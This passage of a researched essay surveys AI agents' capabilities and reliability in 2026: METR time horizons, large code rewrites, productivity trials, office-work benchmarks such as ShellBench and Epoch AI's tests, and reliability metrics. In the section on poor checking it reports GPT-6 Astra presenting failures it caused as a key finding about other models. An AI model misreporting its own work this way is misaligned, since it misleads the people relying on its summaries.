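|---|---|
| 50% | 17 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 3.6 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and even the first is uncertain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Small changes to the curve greatly change the horizons at high success rates. In a March 2026 analysis, Alexander Barry of METR tried other reasonable curves on recent models and found they raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon were twice as long and its 50% horizon stayed the same, its 99% horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 3.6.

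Agents also fail some tasks that should be very easy, which distorts the curve. Barry changed the results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine even though the results were better, because without the early failures the best-fitting curve was much steeper and dropped faster on long tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. An agent that fails more than 1% of even the shortest tasks has no 99% horizon.

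METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the result. If one task in a set of 50 is impossible because of a mistake in its test, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

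The 3.6 minutes is therefore a rough illustration, but an agent that can do a two-day job half the time may be dependable only on jobs of a few minutes. This matters to anyone who wants to use an agent's code unchecked. It matters less when good tests exist, because the agent can try again when the tests catch a failure.

### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

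At the new doubling time of about 110 days, horizons grow tenfold in a year. The seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, for models from 2019 to 2025, implies growth of a little over threefold. In January, METR had already estimated a doubling time faster than its first figure, at 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% range of 107 to 161 days.

The doubling time is much more certain than the horizons themselves. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If the human times were off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

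Some of the likely errors bias the estimates in opposite directions. Barry at METR estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest are probably those whose lengths METR has overestimated most, and correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though he couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%. On the other hand, METR leaves out the times of people who failed. If two people finish a task in an hour and three others give up after a day, counting it as a one-hour task makes it look too easy. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

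METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which could also bias the doubling time. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for others, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they really do. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

Models may also have seen some of the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argued that around a third of the tasks from HCAST, the largest source of METR's longer tasks, had solutions in models' training data. METR's count was lower, at 28 of 157 HCAST tasks with public solutions. When Barry left out every public task, most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. A handful of machine learning tasks caused nearly all of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at machine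 learning tasks in general, so the drop may mostly show how much a few long tasks can affect the result. Transformer considered contamination a minor problem compared with how METR collected its human times.

#### Tasks without a quick test

The update also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Another task was to score philosophical arguments. No program can test whether such an argument works, and models did worse than people at the task, according to Newsroom America.

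The results fit the explanation for why models are so good at code, though two tasks are weak evidence about judgement in general, and METR's staff might be harder to please than other users. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is sceptical of fast-takeoff forecasts, said the results didn't surprise him. Programmers face similar questions that can't be settled by a test when the code is written, such as which feature to build next or how to organise a program that others will have to change over the next ten years.

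### Two very large rewrites

During 2026, engineers used agents on jobs far longer than any in METR's set. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig code. One engineer supervised Claude, and the port took 11 days.

That is almost 49,000 lines a day. Reading them all would have taken ten hours a day at about 80 lines a minute, so the engineer can't have checked each line and must have supervised largely by directing the agents and relying on automatic checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in late 2025, so this account does not come from an outside customer.

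*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, with more than 800,000 lines of Rust in the new version. One engineer drove most of the work with a team's support. He or she put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that team had five people who each cost the company $200,000 a year, their time would have cost between $1 million and $2 million. The $120,000 doesn't include anyone's pay, but the saving still looks very large.

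Rewrites like these are close to ideal tasks for an agent, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results, so they don't have to work out the right answer by hand. Someone designing a new product has no old version to use this way. Engineers can also divide much of a rewrite by file or component, which makes it partly a collection of shorter tasks under METR's definition. These projects therefore don't show that agents have a time horizon of several years.

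Even so, the rewrites are of software that people use, and companies had avoided projects like them for decades because of the cost. They show that a network can do most of a well-specified job even when the job is large.

### Passing the tests and being fit to keep

On most projects, a maintainer reads a change before deciding whether to merge it into the main version. Passing the tests is rarely enough, because the change might still repeat existing code, ignore the project's conventions or fix the reported fault in a way that will cause trouble later.

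SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, takes real problems from open-source projects and uses tests to decide whether an agent has solved them. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 study in which maintainers reviewed recent agents' changes that had passed those tests, and would have merged only about half. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of problems would write code that is ready to merge on about 40%.

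The other half can still be useful. Maintainers turn down people's code too, and they often ask for changes first, but the agents in the study had no chance to respond to comments. METR says that benchmark scores are misleading mainly when people assume agents will be that useful without further feedback or better instructions. A change that needs one more round of comments can still save a programmer a day. But someone has to read each change carefully enough to know which half it belongs to. This is often slow and, as with invoices, can become the largest part of the cost.

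The same doubt applies to the rewrites. Tests can show that 800,000 lines of new code behave like the old code, but not whether an engineer who needs to change the new code in two years will understand it. By then, though, an agent may be making the change instead.

### How much faster people work

The most direct way to measure the benefit of AI is to randomly allow it on some tasks and not others, then compare how long they take. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, though the developers believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

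That result is now out of date, and it only covered developers who knew their own projects extremely well and had less to gain from help. METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained that they didn't trust the trial's results because more and more developers refused to take part, not wanting to do half their tasks without AI.

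This probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI doubles the speed of half of all developers and does nothing for the rest. If everyone in the first half refuses to work without it, the trial includes only the second half and shows no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. And some developers ran several agents at once, so the researchers could no longer tell how much time each task had taken.

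The refusals show that many developers valued AI more than $50 an hour in extra pay, or at least disliked working without it. The 2025 trial is a reason not to treat such opinions as a measurement of speed.

In November 2026 METR piloted a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a machine learning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

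A gain that size from four months of progress is striking, and random assignment makes it more credible than developers' own impressions. But the pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster developers work with either model than without one. It also used a single task, with success measured by the running time of a script, and agents should do best on tasks with such an unusually clear measure of success.

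Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. This overstates the increase in progress, because when code takes less effort to write, people also write code that wouldn't have been worth their time before. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies that coding agents have made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

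### Clean tasks and ordinary work

The main objection to time horizons is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones. Each comes with complete instructions and an automatic test, while a programmer at work may get a vague request, have to ask colleagues what it means, and find that the real problem is somewhere else. Naam argues that benchmarks select for tasks a computer can grade, and cites figures from inside AI companies as evidence of how much difference this makes. He calculates that benchmark scores implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

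METR accepts most of the objection. It says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It also says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code might do the same job much faster.

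That last point may explain part of the gap. If a job takes a newcomer two hours and an insider 20 minutes, an agent that can just manage it has a two-hour horizon on METR's scale and a 20-minute one on a scale based on the insider. Real requests also include some that nobody could complete as written. If a fifth were like that, even a perfect agent couldn't get above 80%. These two effects seem unlikely to account for a factor of more than 100, but Naam's largest ratios compare the companies' figures with an extrapolated horizon, not a measured one. When he matched the same models on both sides, he got the ratios of 33 and 41 mentioned earlier.

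METR also replies that horizons in different fields have risen along similar exponential curves, though from different starting levels. If ordinary work follows the same pattern, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Agents would then do in ordinary work in mid-2028 what they can do in clean tests now.

But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and adding 18 months will not convert one scale into the other. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, especially since employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve. More data of this kind would help settle the question more than another set of clean tasks, even long ones.

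## Office and professional work

Programmers can check new code with thousands of automatic tests, but a person, or a model used in place of one, has to judge whether a client report or a set of building plans is good enough. Several groups have measured how often agents' work meets that standard. Their best scores range from 2.5% to more than 60%, partly because the jobs differ and partly because the groups graded them in very different ways.

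### Comparing agents with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the average task takes such a professional about seven hours. Epoch AI describes one in which a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports and some images into a PDF report on an insurance claim. Another requires an email answering a question about a retirement savings plan.

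Experts then compared the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were approaching industry experts in quality, and that scores were rising at a roughly constant rate.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published a month later by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, had very different results. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architecture, 3D models, animation, audio and web apps. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a paying client would accept them. The best agent succeeded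 on six projects, or 2.5%.

Mazeika told Tech Brew (2025) that agents couldn't yet automate people's jobs, but that things could look very different in five years. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models automate substantially more of the projects than their predecessors did, so the 2.5% figure is out of date for current agents.

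### Marking against a list of criteria

Comparing work by hand is slow and expensive, so other groups use a rubric, a list of criteria that good work must meet. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, uses real projects from more than 300 practitioners in 55 industries, and software marks the results. Yiyou Sun, a main author, said the group built it to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. By July 2026, agents could complete only about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

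Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. The idea came from an earlier experiment by one of its researchers, Anson Ho, who tried to automate his own job and found that the agents failed every task. For the larger test in October 2026, staff gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

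In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would accept only 100% from an employee, and its staff would have rejected or revised every submission from the models. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two newer models in its title, and again none met the employee standard.

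*ShellBench* covers personal errands rather than paid work, but many of them resemble an office assistant's job, such as checking a bill, arranging an appointment or replying to an email. To build it, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by subject, then had developers turn the common kinds into 100 tasks. The request in each task is short, with a median of 43 words, but the agent has to find what it needs among a median of 188 files, some of them out of date or contradictory. A language model grades 90 of the tasks against a rubric, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Code grades the other ten.

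The first edition, in November 2026, covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts, and the December edition covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra still has the best average at 62.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9%, and the worst model averaged 18.8%. With each model at its highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 66.4%. There is no human score to compare these with.

A model's general ability doesn't predict these results very well. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, but Opus 5.5 passed only 47% of attempts on ShellBench.

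### Choosing a restaurant

In one ShellBench task, an agent can do nearly everything right and still fail. A woman called Zainab wants to have dinner with three friends after work. The agent gets 180 files and must pick one restaurant, then write a short text note that explains why the alternatives won't do and names "the exact files" behind the decisive points about budget and timing.

The agent can find the constraints in a saved group chat. Priya can't eat shellfish, including shrimp paste, and Nathan can't eat sesame. The group wants to spend about the usual amount, which is about £35 to £38 each based on old receipts. Zainab leaves Shoreditch at 6:20 and has to be back online by 8:45.

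Then it has to rule out restaurants that only look suitable. Marlowe Bistro is closed for a private event, according to an email from that afternoon, though a web page saved in May lists it as open. Baan Thai's 7:15 table is at its Battersea branch, and the Bloomsbury branch uses shrimp paste and sesame oil. Cicoria Supper Club costs too much once its service fee is included. Kesar Kitchen has confirmed a table for four at 7:15 with both allergies noted, and a £20 voucher brings the cost within the usual budget.

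Agents correctly picked Kesar Kitchen in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but only 220 attempts (26%) met all nine criteria. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name all the required sources, which were the group chat, Zainab's travel calendar, the receipts, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. In one recorded attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of these sources.

The request did ask for the files, so this is a real omission, but Zainab would still have had a good dinner. An agent that named the booking and the receipts might reasonably have thought the voucher list wasn't decisive. Without this criterion, 738 attempts (87%) would have passed. The same omission would matter much more in an expense claim, where an accountant needs the receipts to check the total.

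Koc and colleagues point out that the results can't show which files an agent read. It may have read all five and named only three, or it may have guessed the budget correctly. To find out, the user would have to look through the files, which is the work the agent was supposed to do.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The headline scores measure quite different things:

| Test | Best score | What it counts |
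|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Just under 50% (2025) | Comparisons in which the model's work was as good as a professional's, or better |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025, since higher) | Projects done at least as well as the paid freelancer did them |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 25% (July 2026) | Projects completed, as marked by software |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | 65% (October 2026) | Average share of criteria met |
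| ShellBench | 62.5% (December 2026) | Attempts that met every criterion |

The last two scores are almost equal, but they describe very different levels of performance. Suppose a job has eight criteria and an agent's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. An agent that meets each criterion 65% of the time will meet all eight only about 3% of the time (0.65⁸ ≈ 0.03). To meet all eight in 62.5% of attempts, it has to meet each one about 94% of the time. In practice, failures tend to occur together, so the difference is smaller. But for someone who wants work that is ready to use, Epoch AI's 65% implies a success rate much closer to zero than to two thirds.

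A model does better when its work is compared with a professional's than when it is graded against a fixed standard, because the professional's work has faults too. If strict graders would reject half of all professionals' reports, a model could match the professionals and still fail half the time. Comparisons can also miss serious errors. A reader may well prefer the clearer of two reports without noticing that its total is wrong, whereas a grader using a rubric that includes the total will catch the error.

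How much one error should count depends on the job. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, tried a compromise on 322 jobs for which clients had already accepted a person's work. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote between five and 20 criteria for each job and labeled them as critical, important, optional or pitfall. A job couldn't count as complete if it missed a critical criterion, but it could still pass if it missed an optional one. Under such a rule, the dinner note would probably pass, but a note that ignored Nathan's allergy would not.

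The context an agent is given matters as much as how its work is marked. At work, finding the right information can take longer than writing the answer. In the GDPval task about the insurance claim, the agent receives the two field reports it needs, whereas an agent in ShellBench has to work out which of nearly 200 files it needs and which of two conflicting files is current. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they had more context about the task, so having to find that context would probably lower an agent's score.

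The Remote Labor Index's projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, and longer projects give an agent more chances to go wrong. Length can't be the whole explanation, because agents failed more than a third of ShellBench's errands, and someone who already knew Zainab's friends could probably choose the restaurant in a few minutes.

The type of file required probably explains much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks often end in a document, spreadsheet or email, which language models are good at producing. A freelancer who designs a kitchen has to deliver drawings and a 3D model that open correctly, match each other and look right from every side. An agent may understand the design but not use the software well enough to produce those files.

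The choice of occupations also affects the scores. *Agents' Last Exam* finds only 16 of its 55 industries in GDPval and 14 in the Remote Labor Index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that broad coverage is a mistake, because they expect the most advanced models to matter most in a few valuable fields. Their 206 tasks cover areas such as chip design, finance and law and leave out government and real estate. That selection makes sense for someone deciding which expensive model to buy, but a forecast of how many tasks networks will do has to include ordinary tasks, many of which will go to cheap models.

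It is also hard to measure how much real work agent tests cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 43 sets of agent tests to 1,016 occupations and found that tasks often name the job but not the activities needed to do it. For example, a test may include an accountant's final report but leave out the week spent asking colleagues for missing receipts.

### How agents fail

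**Missed instructions** seem to be the most common problem. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 51% of failures in the November edition of ShellBench came from agents that found the right information but left part of the job undone. The missing sources in the dinner task are a mild case. In another task, an agent had to plan around a child's school pickup, and 646 of 846 attempts didn't cover it properly. An answer could fail just by not mentioning the pickup. A parent would probably notice the omission, but the plan would be useless.

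Wrong facts are more dangerous because the work can look complete. In a task about freight charges, 340 of 846 attempts failed a check for recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or releasing June charges with May's. The workspaces contain old and conflicting records, so an agent can get a figure wrong by copying it from the wrong file.

ShellBench counts the freight error as a safety failure, a category that also includes revealing private information or missing a warning. In December, 17.1% of attempts failed at least one safety criterion, up from 15.7% in November, mainly because several of the seven newly added models did badly. The four best OpenAI models failed in about 10% of attempts. Of the attempts that met all the ordinary criteria, 11.2% still failed a safety criterion. Koc and colleagues caution that these figures don't measure harm, since the rubric counts small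 and serious lapses the same way.

**Poor checking** caused the most revealing failure in Epoch AI's test. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much they could write (their token budget) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have read a few of the empty results and raised the limit. GPT-6 Astra instead presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the summary would have been misled about the models' abilities.

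In the Remote Labor Index, 35.7% of failures involved incomplete or malformed work, according to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article. An agent should be able to catch many of these by opening its own file before handing it over. In ShellBench, 940 attempts (1.1%) failed every criterion on their task, probably because they produced no usable result, though faults in the surrounding software may have caused some of these failures.

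**Weak judgement** is the hardest failure to describe in a rubric. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic and supplied many examples of its house style. The model put so much information into the chart that it was hard to read, while one of Epoch AI's designers made a simple, clean one. Each extra detail may have been accurate and relevant, but someone still had to decide to leave it out.

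*DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 tax jobs from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, includes an example of an agent omitting relevant information. A client called Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But the rule requires a seller to have lived in the home for two of the previous five years, so Anna would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. The agent didn't mention this deadline, which a good accountant would have done even though Anna hadn't asked about it.

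### Are the low scores too low?

These tests arguably make agents look worse than they are. A strict rubric cut the success rate at choosing a restaurant from 98% to 26%, and 77 of ShellBench's 90 rubric-marked tasks include a criterion about naming sources. Epoch AI also didn't let the models ask questions or revise their work, although a new employee would do both. If a colleague had told Fable 5.1 that a chart was too busy, the model might well have fixed it in a minute.

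Agents can often meet criteria that they miss on a particular attempt. *JobBench* (2026), which covers 35 occupations, ran several agents on each task several times, and 95.4% of the criteria were met in at least one attempt. No single attempt necessarily met all of these criteria, but the result suggests that agents have much of the ability they need and fail to use it consistently.

Scores are also rising quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. The business professor Ethan Mollick used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and called it "almost" AGI, which he defined as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) wrote that the remaining gaps were no longer simple errors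 or made-up facts, which made them harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits the failures in judgement above better than the freight payments.

A test can hide progress when its makers replace tasks that have become too easy. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If the task had stayed in with a perfect score, the leaders' average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. More importantly, Epoch AI's staff now use a network to partly automate this step, which they used to do themselves.

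The marking of ShellBench may not be as harsh as it looks, though. To check the model that did the marking, Koc and colleagues had people judge a sample of individual criteria. People agreed with only 64 of the model's 80 fails, so some attempts failed unfairly. But they also rejected 12 of its 198 passes, or 6%. An attempt has to pass every criterion, so the more criteria there are, the more likely it is that at least one pass was wrong. If wrong passes were spread evenly, about 39% of attempts that passed eight criteria would include at least one that a person would have failed (1 − 0.94⁸ ≈ 0.39). Wrong passes are probably concentrated in a few unclear criteria, and the sample is small, but it's not at all clear that human markers would have given higher scores.

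High scores can also mislead, because the easiest way to make a task gradable is to remove what makes it hard. An expert who writes a test task usually defines the problem, gathers the files and states what the answer should look like. At work, those steps can be most of the job. *JobBench* removes even more of the difficulty, because it includes only tasks on which the agents' attempts together met more than 90% of the criteria. This is a sensible way to remove faulty tasks, but it also removes sound tasks that are beyond current agents. METR's time horizons have a similar limitation. Mollick's definition of AGI excludes dealing with other people, and he says it therefore leaves out most actual jobs.

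The argument that the marking was too harsh is convincing for the dinner task but weak for the failed experiment, where the agent's conclusion was wrong by any standard. Overall, the evidence supports a fairly optimistic forecast for tasks that someone has already defined well, but a much more cautious one for whole jobs. Epoch AI's results also support this, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing and interpreting experiments.

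### What a partly reliable agent is worth

Agents can save time even when they fail these tests. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the Remote Labor Index, told HRD America (*Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*) that agents helped speed up work that a person still reviews, so that a 30-minute task might take ten minutes.

Suppose a report takes an analyst three hours to write, and checking an agent's draft takes half an hour. If the draft is good, the analyst is done. If it isn't, the analyst throws it away and starts again. The average time is then

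0.5 + (1 − p) × 3 hours

where p is the agent's chance of success. At 60% the average is 1.7 hours, which saves a lot of time. At 25% it is 2.75 hours, which saves very little, and at 2.5% it is 3.4 hours, so the analyst would be better off without the agent. The agent saves time when its success rate is higher than the time needed for checking divided by the time needed for doing the work, which here is one in six. In practice, a failed draft is often worth repairing, and that lowers the bar further.

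Whether the agent saves time depends on how quickly the analyst can spot a bad draft. A broken file is obvious when opened, and checking the invoices reveals a duplicate payment in a few minutes. But to notice that Anna's advice lacks a deadline, a reviewer has to know the tax rule and think through her case from the beginning. If checking took two hours instead of half an hour, the agent would have to succeed on more than two thirds of its attempts to save any time.

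## Whether a system succeeds every time

An agent with a 60% success rate might complete the same 60% of an analyst's reports every time, or it might have a 60% chance of completing each one. In the first case the analyst can learn which reports to give the agent, but in the second the agent might fail on any report.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. An attempt passed only if it left the company's records exactly as they should be. Two models with almost the same average behaved very differently:

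| | Average success | Tasks it always completed | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks it never completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Even 20 successes out of 20 don't prove that an agent will always complete a task. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each attempt would have a 36% chance of passing all 20.

### One success or all of them

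Researchers use two measures to separate these patterns. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k because these agents can't give a customer several answers and keep the best. Pass@k was designed for tasks like programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that worked.

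If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds three times out of five. There are ten ways to choose two attempts. Both succeed in three of them and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

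Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of shop tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only about 2% all eight times (0.61⁸), so it must have been very dependable on some tasks and poor on others. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), newer coding agents also scored two to three times lower when all three attempts had to succeed than when one was enough.

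### GPT-5 near its limit

In 2025, METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's estimated 50% time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This split is still informative, although METR (2026) later raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% after adding tasks.

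Compare this with an agent whose every attempt is a coin flip. If GPT-5 has an even chance on the mixed tasks, both agents average 50%:

| | Succeeds on all of eight attempts | Succeeds at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's pattern | About a third of tasks | About two thirds |
| Coin flips | 0.4% | 99.6% |

METR usually runs each task only six or eight times, so the first figure could be too high. If GPT-5 really had a 90% chance of completing each task in its best third, it would complete about 14% of all the tasks eight times in a row, which is still far above 0.4%.

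A company that handles the same kinds of request every day would do better with GPT-5's pattern. It could give the agent the third of tasks that it completes reliably and leave the rest to people, though retrying would not help with the tasks on which the agent always fails. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would need all its work checked. But if a quick test can show whether an attempt succeeded, a few attempts will nearly always produce a success, which makes that agent better suited to programming.

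To use the first pattern, the company has to find out which tasks the system completes dependably. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that repeating the same tasks makes the results for those tasks more certain but does not reduce the uncertainty about tasks outside the test. If a company has a budget for 1,000 attempts, the paper's formula implies that, with GPT-5's pattern, running 50 tasks 20 times each would give an average with a standard error of about six percentage points. Running 500 tasks twice each would reduce it to two. However, two attempts reveal little about whether the system is dependable on any particular task.

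### Princeton's reliability tests

The broadest evaluation of reliability comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
- **Robustness** is whether it still succeeds when a user rewords the request, a tool fails or data arrives in a different format.
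- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules, such as the need to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm this could do.

The description of Princeton University's *Key Findings* also lists abstention, meaning declining a task. The paper has no separate dimension for abstention, but its predictability dimension covers deferring to others when uncertain.

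Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other was the airline part of *τ-bench*, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times, then tried reworded requests, altered data formats and simulated faults such as timeouts. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

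Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents handled faulty tools well, but some did worse when a request was reworded. Safety improved, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The overall score has improved slowly partly because it averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and robustness has little room to improve. Every agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores at least 0.84 out of 1 for robustness, while predictability scores range from 0.43 to 0.84.

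Consistency of results has a different problem, which is that the score can fall when an agent improves. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. This keeps consistency separate from ability, as intended, but an agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time falls from 1 to 0. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeded on 17% of attempts and scored 0.80 for consistent results, almost as high as the 0.83 of the agent ranked first for reliability.

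Newer models may be more consistent. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 completed 241 tasks on every attempt and GPT-6 Astra completed 231. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for only 82, even though its average was higher than GPT-6 Astra's. But GPT-6 Astra also failed every attempt at 147 tasks, more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The software around a model also affects how often it succeeds, but Rabanser and colleagues used only one set-up for each benchmark. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several set-ups on 17 programming tasks. Most of the gains over a single pass came from succeeding more often on tasks the models could already solve.

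### Knowing how often, and knowing which

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that when an agent reports 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Discrimination means that it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than the ones it gets wrong.

An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right and reports 70% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30 mistakes. Suppose another agent gets the same 70 right, but reports 99% confidence in those and 90% in the 30 it gets wrong. It is badly overconfident, but a person who checked every answer with confidence below 95% would find all the mistakes.

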